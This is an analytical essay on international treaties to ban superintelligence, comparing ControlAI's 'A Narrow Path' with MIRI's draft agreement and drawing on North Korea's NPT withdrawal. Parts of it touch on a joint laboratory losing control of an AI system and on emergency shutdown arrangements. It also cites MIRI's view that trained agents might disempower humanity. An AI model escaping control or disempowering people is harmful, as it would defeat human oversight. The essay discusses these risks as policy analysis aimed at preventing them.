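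In the study's scenario, China's chip factories catch up, and its leaders decide that advanced AI is worth more than the treaty and begin secret work. The United States finds out and does the same, and the treaty collapses. The scenario is just as plausible with the roles reversed, and the study acknowledges that the United States and its leading laboratories may currently be the bigger obstacle to governing AI.

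The study's precedents include countries that cheated and countries that left. North Korea stayed in the NPT until it was able to develop nuclear weapons. Russia left a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe when the limits got in the way of its regional aims. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when missile defence became a higher priority, after giving the required six months' notice. That exit was lawful, and inspectors could not have prevented it. A treaty on superintelligence needs to discourage both secret violations and lawful departures, and better inspections help much more with violations.

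To keep China and the United States in the treaty, the study proposes both pressure and rewards from the start. Countries that stayed out or defected would face strict sanctions or trade restrictions. Rewards for members would include prestige and influence, access to markets and to advanced chips with built-in controls, roles in projects such as GUARD, and exclusive use of the best models that had passed safety tests. Members would also promise early on that anyone who developed safe and very profitable general AI would share some of the benefits.

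Access to chips is probably the best reward for bringing China into the treaty but the worst for keeping it in, since chips stop working as a reward once a country can make its own. Exclusive use of tested models has a similar problem, because the treaty holds back the most capable AI and a country that defects can eventually build something better. Shared benefits might last longer, but they depend on the winner keeping its promise when it no longer needs anyone's help. Trade sanctions are the most lasting incentive, because even a country with its own chips wants to sell its other goods.

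The study's most useful point is about timing. A government that depends on imported chips today can be persuaded to accept permanent inspections, a long notice period and automatic sanctions for fairly little in return. Once it makes its own chips, the other members will have to offer much more for the same concessions, if they can get them at all. Members should therefore settle those terms when the treaty opens for signature. A Narrow Path leaves them to institutions set up later.

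ControlAI helped to host the sprint that produced these criticisms, but none of the authors' replies in the forum discussion of *A Narrow Path* deals with defection by states.

### Breach clauses in the MIRI draft

MIRI's draft shows what A Narrow Path would need to add. Its limits are stricter than those in ControlAI's policy brief. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Under Article I, only members could own AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and members would have to "assist, or not impede" reasonable efforts to stop development in other countries. A country that stayed out would therefore be denied these chips from the first day, even though it had broken no promise.

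The draft also restricts research, partly to stop defectors from escaping the limits on chips. In a version on the book's website, *Article VIII* covers better methods for creating the most advanced models, training across many sites or on consumer hardware, AI other than machine learning, and advances in making AI chips. This goes much further than A Narrow Path's ban on AIs that improve other AIs. It also makes defecting less attractive, because it slows the progress in chip making that would let a member do without the others. However, China has spent years trying to end its dependence on foreign chips, and would be unlikely to accept these restrictions unless the United States gave up something comparable.

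Article XII sets out the penalties, which the draft calls Protective Actions. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), states could begin with sanctions and restrictions on assets. If other methods failed, they would have the right to carry out narrow cyberattacks or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. Article XI adds a process for settling disputes, so that states don't take such action unnecessarily.

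An agreed right to attack might deter a small country that would otherwise hope to escape notice. It would do much less to deter China or the United States, since nobody is likely to bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear missiles. A member might also attack on the basis of bad intelligence. The dispute process should reduce that danger, but the accused state could go on training its model while diplomats argued. A right for individual states to act also fits poorly with A Narrow Path's preference for coordinated action. The plan could instead require a joint decision, although that would be slower still.

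The Executive Council in MIRI's draft treaty is another weak point. It would start with two members, the United States and China, because any serious agreement needs both. If one defected, it would still hold half the seats on the body responsible for dealing with it. The draft allows more members to be added, but that would help only if the council could act against one of its founders.

Article XV of the draft also covers withdrawal. In an online discussion, one reader called its terms "undercooked" and asked what superpower would give power to a body if it could never take that power back. The reader recalled that the Soviet Union had refused an American offer after the Second World War to put nuclear weapons under international control. Someone replying on behalf of the drafters admitted to a lack of expertise and little confidence in the particular terms, but argued that the wording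 matters less than the circumstances, because a state that leaves would lose its access to AI chips or risk having the other members disrupt its work.

This reply is convincing for a country that imports its chips, but much less so for one that makes its own and has nuclear weapons, because neither threat would worry it much. The reader also asked how the agreement would start. If China proposed it, American politicians could say that China only wanted to slow the US down. The first two members would also have to join before there was a coalition to put pressure on countries that stayed out. MIRI's plan to introduce the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building, is a partial answer.

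MIRI does not promise that any of this would work. Its draft lists countries outside the agreement and secret projects by member states as two ways the agreement could fail. Leaders might then have to weigh the risk that a secret project would succeed against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. MIRI describes this choice honestly but doesn't help leaders make it. Its draft has far more penalties and backup measures than A Narrow Path, but neither plan says what to do if they all fail.

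### How North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT is the best-known case of a state leaving a treaty to build the weapon the treaty forbids. Article X of the NPT lets a member leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but the member must give the other members and the United Nations Security Council three months' notice and explain what those events are.

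North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In early 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked to inspect two sites because its findings did not match North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had made. North Korea responded in March by giving notice that it would leave the treaty. The Security Council called on it to reconsider, the United States opened talks, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. Under a deal with the United States in October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors.

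The deal broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. The oil shipments stopped, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The IAEA reported the withdrawal to the Security Council, which met in April but agreed on no action. Several rounds of talks followed. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, three years and nine months after it left. North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017.

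Under *A Narrow Path*, the first difficulty would be detecting a violation. The IAEA caught the discrepancy in North Korea's account because its inspectors were already there. Phase 0 would have no international inspectors, so a similar state could misreport its training runs for years. Members might learn of the violation only from a defector, an intelligence agency or the finished model.

A notice period would also be riskier than it is under the NPT, where three months was tolerable because North Korea needed several years to produce a tested weapon. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could pass ControlAI's licensing threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 28 hours and reach 78 times the threshold in 90 days. Real training runs are less efficient, but even at a third of full speed the state would reach 26 times the threshold before its withdrawal took legal effect.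 Barnett estimates that 10,000 to 100,000 chips might be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, so a state allowed to keep its chips running could have time to train one during the notice period.

Nuclear experts use "breakout time" to mean the time a state needs to get the material for a weapon after deciding to build one. MIRI considers lengthening the equivalent for AI by dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, so that a country that wanted to defect might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI decided against this to preserve safe uses of AI, and A Narrow Path makes the same choice by allowing large data centres under licence. The choice is reasonable, but it means members must be able to respond within days.

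The 1994 deal is the most encouraging part of the North Korean case because it kept the plutonium programme frozen for eight years at modest cost. An AI deal that lasted as long would cover 40% of the twenty years that A Narrow Path needs. If a state gave notice that it was leaving the treaty, members could offer it money, energy or a security guarantee in exchange for leaving its data centres under seal. But while inspectors watched the plutonium plant at Yongbyon, North Korea pursued enriched uranium elsewhere. A state might similarly let inspectors seal its largest data centre and train models at smaller sites that nobody had found.

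The NPT survived, and MIRI puts its membership at 191. Japan and South Korea did not build nuclear weapons in response to North Korea. Besides North Korea, the only countries outside the treaty that have nuclear weapons today are India, Pakistan and Israel, and none of them ever signed it. That is a considerable success for an arms control agreement. A treaty against superintelligence with the same record would have failed, because each of the four exceptions would be a chance for someone to build it, and MIRI notes that a breakout cannot be allowed to happen even once.

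The page on the book's website offers some reassurance by pointing out that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons against its enemies. Its leaders understand that nobody wins a nuclear war, so they keep the weapons in storage. The comparison doesn't help much, because a government builds a superintelligence in order to use it. If Miotti is right about the danger, a state could also lose control of one without deciding to attack anybody.

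Negotiators could use this history to write better exit terms into a treaty based on A Narrow Path. The treaty could require a state that gives notice of withdrawal to hand its large chip clusters to inspectors the same day, and could treat expelling inspectors as a breach, without waiting for a formal withdrawal. Sanctions could then start automatically unless members voted to stop them, so one reluctant power couldn't block the response as easily as in 2003. These terms wouldn't force a determined nuclear power to comply, but the other members would know exactly when to respond and would have several weeks' head start.

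Members would also need to agree on whether to stay bound by the treaty after one of them defects. In the study's scenario, the treaty ends because a second country follows the first in defecting. Members could agree in advance to stay bound while they deal with a small country that leaves. If the United States or China left, the other would be very unlikely to stay bound for long, and a promise to do so would not be believable.

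A fallback for that case would have to be a narrower agreement that both countries might still want while competing. They could keep ControlAI's proposed emergency hotline and the ban on AIs that improve other AIs, and drop the general limits on training. The ban would be hard to verify, because each side would have to trust the other's word about how its laboratories do research or let inspectors interview the researchers. The narrower agreement would protect the world much less than the full treaty, but two rivals could adopt it within days if their diplomats had already written it.

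## If twenty years pass without a safe way to build superintelligence

If governments passed the laws, kept the treaty and stopped anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years, Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path* would have met its goal. Governments would then have to decide whether to keep the ban, and researchers might still have no safe design.

### Why twenty years

Miotti told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that the twenty-year figure is "essentially a forcing function" for checking the plan's measures. He chose twenty because governments take years to build institutions, scientists take years to lay the foundations of a new field, and people usually underestimate how long such work takes. He thinks countries could finish sooner if they moved unusually fast, but he finds that people who know how institutions are built tend to think twenty years may be too short.

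*A Narrow Path* estimated in 2024 that companies might build superintelligence within three to fifteen years. The twenty-year ban would last longer than that, but nobody has a good estimate of when someone could build superintelligence safely.

The podcast's host suggested that the world should hold off until the safety problems are solved, and that twenty years gives people a figure to rally around. Miotti agreed, and elsewhere in the interview he spoke of "at least 20 years", so he seems to mean the number as a minimum. The plan's summary omits this, so a lawmaker who copied its wording, "for the next 20 years", would write a ban that expires.

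### How the ban would end

The summary has no rule for ending the ban and doesn't name anyone to make that decision. An expiry date would probably be the worst choice. Companies could prepare for it in advance. At the rate of progress that Patel and Han measured, a given model would take about 300,000 times less computing power after twenty years. When the ban ended, the race would resume with two decades of better methods, and a dangerous training run might no longer need a data centre visible from space.

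The NPT had a better arrangement. Its first term was twenty-five years, after which members had to meet and decide by majority vote whether to extend it indefinitely or for a further fixed period. The treaty did not give them the option of letting it lapse, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. A treaty on superintelligence could copy this clause almost word for word, although a vote would not stop a great power from leaving.

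The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition with no fixed end date. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. MIRI's draft agreement is also open-ended.

These conditions are sensible, but they are too vague for a treaty. Suppose nine out of ten scientists are certain that a design is safe, and the tenth thinks it has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Many people would call that a consensus, but if all ten are equally likely to be right, the chance of extinction is 2%, or 160 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. A treaty would need to state how much risk is acceptable and whose estimates count. It would also need to state which public has to agree,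 since a referendum in Switzerland would not show that people in Indonesia, who would face the same danger, had agreed.

Governments also cannot rely on testing a superintelligence before they allow it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that researchers do not yet know how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A good test for ending the ban would have to come from the research in Phase 2.

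### What Phase 2 has to discover

Phase 2 aims at transformative AI, not superintelligence, and Miotti would keep every system below the line between them, with a safety factor. The ban on superintelligence might therefore never end, even if the research succeeded completely and showed how close to the line people could safely go.

The first task is to measure what AI systems can do. Miotti compares this to measuring temperature, which people could judge only by putting their hands in hot and cold water until someone invented a reliable scale. Today's benchmarks show that one model scores two points higher than another, but not whether either could do 80% or 90% of a salesperson's job. Miotti wants governments, economists and computer scientists to give AI systems the same tasks as remote workers and record where the systems fail.

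Researchers would then need a theory that predicts a system's capabilities from its data and computing power. The "scaling laws" that developers use today predict only that a larger model will be more capable in general.

Phase 2 would also develop engineering that is safe by design. Engineers would write a formal specification, an exact mathematical statement of what a system must and must not do, and then prove that the system meets it. Engineers already do this for some military helicopter and nuclear software. Miotti does not expect a complete proof for a whole AI system at first. Engineers could start with its core components, or prove something narrower, such as that the system cannot do serious damage with a fixed amount of computing power and no internet access.

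Proving that a system meets its specification is becoming much easier, because AI is now very good at writing proofs that a computer can check. Writing the specification is harder. An engineer can state exactly what it means for a helicopter's control software to respond within ten milliseconds, but nobody has done the same for "do not manipulate anyone". Even a perfect proof would be of little use if the specification left out the behaviour that mattered.

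The podcast's host doubted that theory usually comes first, since people built steam engines before they understood thermodynamics and improved them by learning from failures. Miotti replied that people can try again after a factory explosion, but a failed superintelligence might leave nobody to do so. He also thinks researchers can learn a lot by experimenting on weaker systems.

The main uncertainty in Phase 2 is whether researchers can learn anything about stronger systems from those experiments. The ban would prevent them from measuring a superintelligence, so they would have to estimate where the line is by extrapolating from weaker systems. Miotti mentioned nuclear tests that far exceeded their designers' predictions. In the best-known case, the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, the bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as expected because one form of lithium reacted in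 a way the physicists had not foreseen. Although the physicists had a good theory and had tested other bombs, a safety factor of two would have been too small.

Much of this work could start before Phase 1 is complete. Miotti wants governments to start work on the benchmarks now, through their AI safety institutes, and has asked mathematicians to work on specifications. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) supports an early start, arguing that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other initiatives fail, and that research by one country alone could make every country's practices safer.

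Starting early on the predictive theory is risky because it would also help developers. If the theory predicted exactly which data and how much computing power produce a given ability, a laboratory could use it to build a system with that ability. Governments should therefore begin with measurement and formal proof, which are less useful for building more powerful systems, and leave the predictive theory until the treaty is working.

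### GUARD, the joint laboratory

GUARD stands for Global Unit for AI Research and Development. Miotti compares it to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund. GUARD could do more advanced research than the law would let private companies do, under the kind of security governments use for military secrets. It would share what it had proved safe with the countries that signed the treaty. Some results might go only to governments, because a much stronger version of AlphaFold could help someone design a new pathogen even if it never acted on its own.

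One reader of the forum post described the plan as a variant of a Manhattan Project for AI, with more attention to international stability and a ban on competitors. This is a fair description, and earlier proposals by the same people were even more explicit. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, *Taking control* would have let only MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium, develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Tolga Bilge, who later helped to write *A Narrow Path*, proposed a joint laboratory for models above 10²³ FLOP and a complete ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵, which would have let the laboratory use up to 250 times as much compute per model as anyone else.

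GUARD needs a similar ceiling, but the summary of *A Narrow Path* does not give one. Miotti's account does not exempt GUARD from the ban on superintelligence, but it is less clear whether the ban on AIs that improve other AIs would apply. If it did not, GUARD could use AIs to improve other AIs, which the plan forbids everywhere else because people could not keep up with the process. The summary also leaves out who would appoint the director and how member states would vote.

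CERN is a good model for sharing GUARD's costs but a poor one for guarding its secrets. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results and keeps it out of military work, so armies have little reason to seize it, whereas GUARD would hold models that armies would want.

GUARD could also lose control of a system. Miotti mentions strict safety protocols, but neither he nor the summary sets out what should happen if they fail. The emergency shutdown in Phase 0 relies on a national regulator giving orders to a company, whereas GUARD would answer to many governments. The international inspection agency is the natural choice to control a shutdown, provided it can cut the power without asking GUARD's director. In June 2026 OpenAI's staff decided not to stop an evaluation after a security alert, and the staff of a laboratory funded by dozens of governments might be even more reluctant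 to stop one.

Having a single laboratory still helps. If five competing companies each had a 3% chance per year of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one did would be about 14% per year. GUARD could be four times as likely to lose control as any one of them, and the risk would still be slightly lower, at 12%. However, its systems would be more advanced than theirs, so an accident could be worse.

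The other danger is that one state takes GUARD over. GUARD's computers have to be in some country, and that country could use its army to seize them. Miotti says that GUARD exists partly to make a credible commitment to share the benefits, so that nobody takes the technology for themselves. That commitment would be least reliable just after GUARD had succeeded, when its models were worth the most.

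In 1946, the designers of atomic control also had to plan for a country seizing an international plant on its territory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* links proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI research to the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch Plans, American proposals to put dangerous atomic work under an international authority. The Acheson-Lilienthal report accepted that the authority could not defend a plant against its host country. It proposed spreading the plants among several countries, so that seizing one would be an unmistakable warning and the other countries would have plants of their own.

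GUARD could spread its data centres in the same way, but this would protect it less well. A country that seized an atomic plant would still have had to make bombs, but it could use a finished model the same day. Each extra site would also be another place to steal models from. GUARD could reduce the danger by encrypting its models and dividing the key among its members, so that, for example, three of five had to agree before a model would run. A host country could still seize the machines while a model was running on them, or detain the researchers.

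Another forum comment suggested that the industry might accept the plan more readily if GUARD sold stock and subscriptions, as companies do. Subscriptions are reasonable for systems that GUARD has already shown to be safe. Stock is a bad idea because shareholders would want quick releases, and the purpose of a joint laboratory is to escape that pressure.

### How long a ban can last

If a ban has the same chance p of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for three values of p.

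| Chance of collapse each year | Survives 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 82% |
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 55% | 45% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 21% | 13% |

A ban that is 90% likely to last twenty years can therefore have only about a 0.5% chance of collapsing each year. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years and the NPT has lasted more than fifty, so a 2% or 3% yearly risk of formal collapse may be realistic. But Miotti also cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it in 1972. A ban on superintelligence would have failed if a country secretly violated it in this way, even if the treaty remained in force.

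The yearly risk of the ban failing would probably rise over time, because cheating gets easier as training gets cheaper. If the risk starts at 1% and rises by 0.2 percentage points each year, it reaches 4.8% in the twentieth year. The ban then has an 83% chance of surviving its first decade and, if it does, a 67% chance of surviving the second, or 55% overall. On these numbers, keeping the ban for another twenty years would be much harder than keeping it for the first twenty.

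The ban also has to last long enough for the research to succeed. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that researchers solve the safety problem and a 2% chance that the ban collapses first. After twenty years, there is a 55% chance that they have solved it, a 22% chance that the ban has collapsed, and a 23% chance that neither has happened. In that last case, governments would have kept every promise in Phase 0 and still have no safe way to build superintelligence. If the ban expired then, the chance of success would stay at 55%. A renewal clause would be easy to write, and on these assumptions, renewing the ban until researchers succeed or it collapses would raise the chance to 71%.

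### If the research fails

*A Narrow Path* has no fallback plan if the research fails, but the default outcome is tolerable. If Phase 2 produces nothing, people can go on living under the ban with the AI that the law permits, which Miotti expects to automate most work. This only helps if the ban has no expiry date and people remain willing to accept its burdens.

The plan involves a good deal of government control. The podcast's host raised the objection that an international body with power over what everyone on Earth may build is a kind of authoritarianism. Miotti answered that nobody may build a nuclear bomb in their backyard either, and few people mind. He added that if dangerous AI spreads first, governments will need far more surveillance later to contain it.

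His reply is convincing for the early years, when only a few companies can train dangerous models. But the efficiency estimates suggest that by the twentieth year a single good chip could be enough to train one. Enforcing the ban would then mean watching everyone who owned such a chip. Miotti's argument about surveillance would begin to apply to the ban, which is the best reason to want a way to end it.

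In an online discussion of MIRI's draft, one participant who favoured a managed slowdown over a halt complained that MIRI had no exit plan. Another replied that the draft creates an international body that can change the rules once someone brings it a credible safety case, and that people who know more should make that decision when the time comes. The first answered that if the body began to approve development, the result would be a managed slowdown.

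The second participant is right that nobody can write the technical standard now, but a treaty can still settle who decides, how large a majority they need and what happens if they cannot agree. With only two founding members, MIRI's Executive Council could easily deadlock. If it does, the ban should continue, because superintelligence should not be allowed by default when the council cannot agree that it is safe.

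*AI 2040: Plan A*, the July 2026 essay that Axios previewed, proposes slowing research, forcing laboratories to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries, so that superintelligence arrives over "maybe a decade or so". Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, who both worked on *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo told Axios that delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems. GUARD would do nearly the opposite, preventing a race by putting the most advanced work in one place.

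Supporters of a slowdown make two main arguments against a long halt. First, agreements break down. The participant who favoured a slowdown reported that such a regime often collapsed in war games. Second, safety researchers need more than time. More capable AIs could assist them and would be better subjects for experiments, so banning such AIs slows the research that the ban is meant to allow time for. Sceptics reply that an AI able to solve the hard parts of the safety problem would already be too dangerous to trust.

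The choice between the ban and the slowdown can depend on how dangerous stronger AIs are. In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, a ban that governments keep renewing succeeds 71% of the time. Suppose that stronger AIs raise the researchers' yearly chance of success from 5% to 12% and add a yearly chance of catastrophe of d percentage points, while the agreement's yearly chance of collapse stays at 2%. The slowdown then succeeds with probability 12/(12 + 2 + d), which is 80% if d is 1 and 60% if d is 6. The two plans are equally likely to succeed when d is 2.8, so people who agree about everything else could reasonably choose different plans because their estimates of d differ by a few percentage points.

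MIRI holds that current training methods do not produce agents that people could trust not to disempower humanity if the agents had the ability, which implies a high d. It argues that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that governments should prepare for a long pause because they can always shorten it. Society would also need time to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power. The advice to prepare for a long halt is sound if governments expect the agreement to hold. If they thought it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, they should put more effort into research that could produce results within the first decade.

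A forum reader who broadly agreed with *A Narrow Path* suggested adding a further phase to raise human intelligence. Smarter researchers might solve a safety problem that no one else could, and they would not pose the same danger as a machine that nobody understands. The participant who favoured a slowdown also mentioned this as the course to take if controlled AIs could not do the safety research. Raising human intelligence is the only one of these proposals that is a true fallback for Phase 2.

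This fallback would have to start early. If governments waited until year 20 and then relied on genetic methods such as embryo selection, the first children would be 25 in year 45. With a 2% yearly risk of collapse, the ban would have a 40% chance of lasting that long. If the first children were born in year 5, they would be 25 in year 30, and the ban's chance of lasting would be 55%. Methods that worked on adults would be faster, but nobody has one that raises intelligence by nearly enough. Many people would object to embryo selection for intelligence, so a government that wanted this fallback would have to win that argument long before it knew whether Phase 2 had failed.
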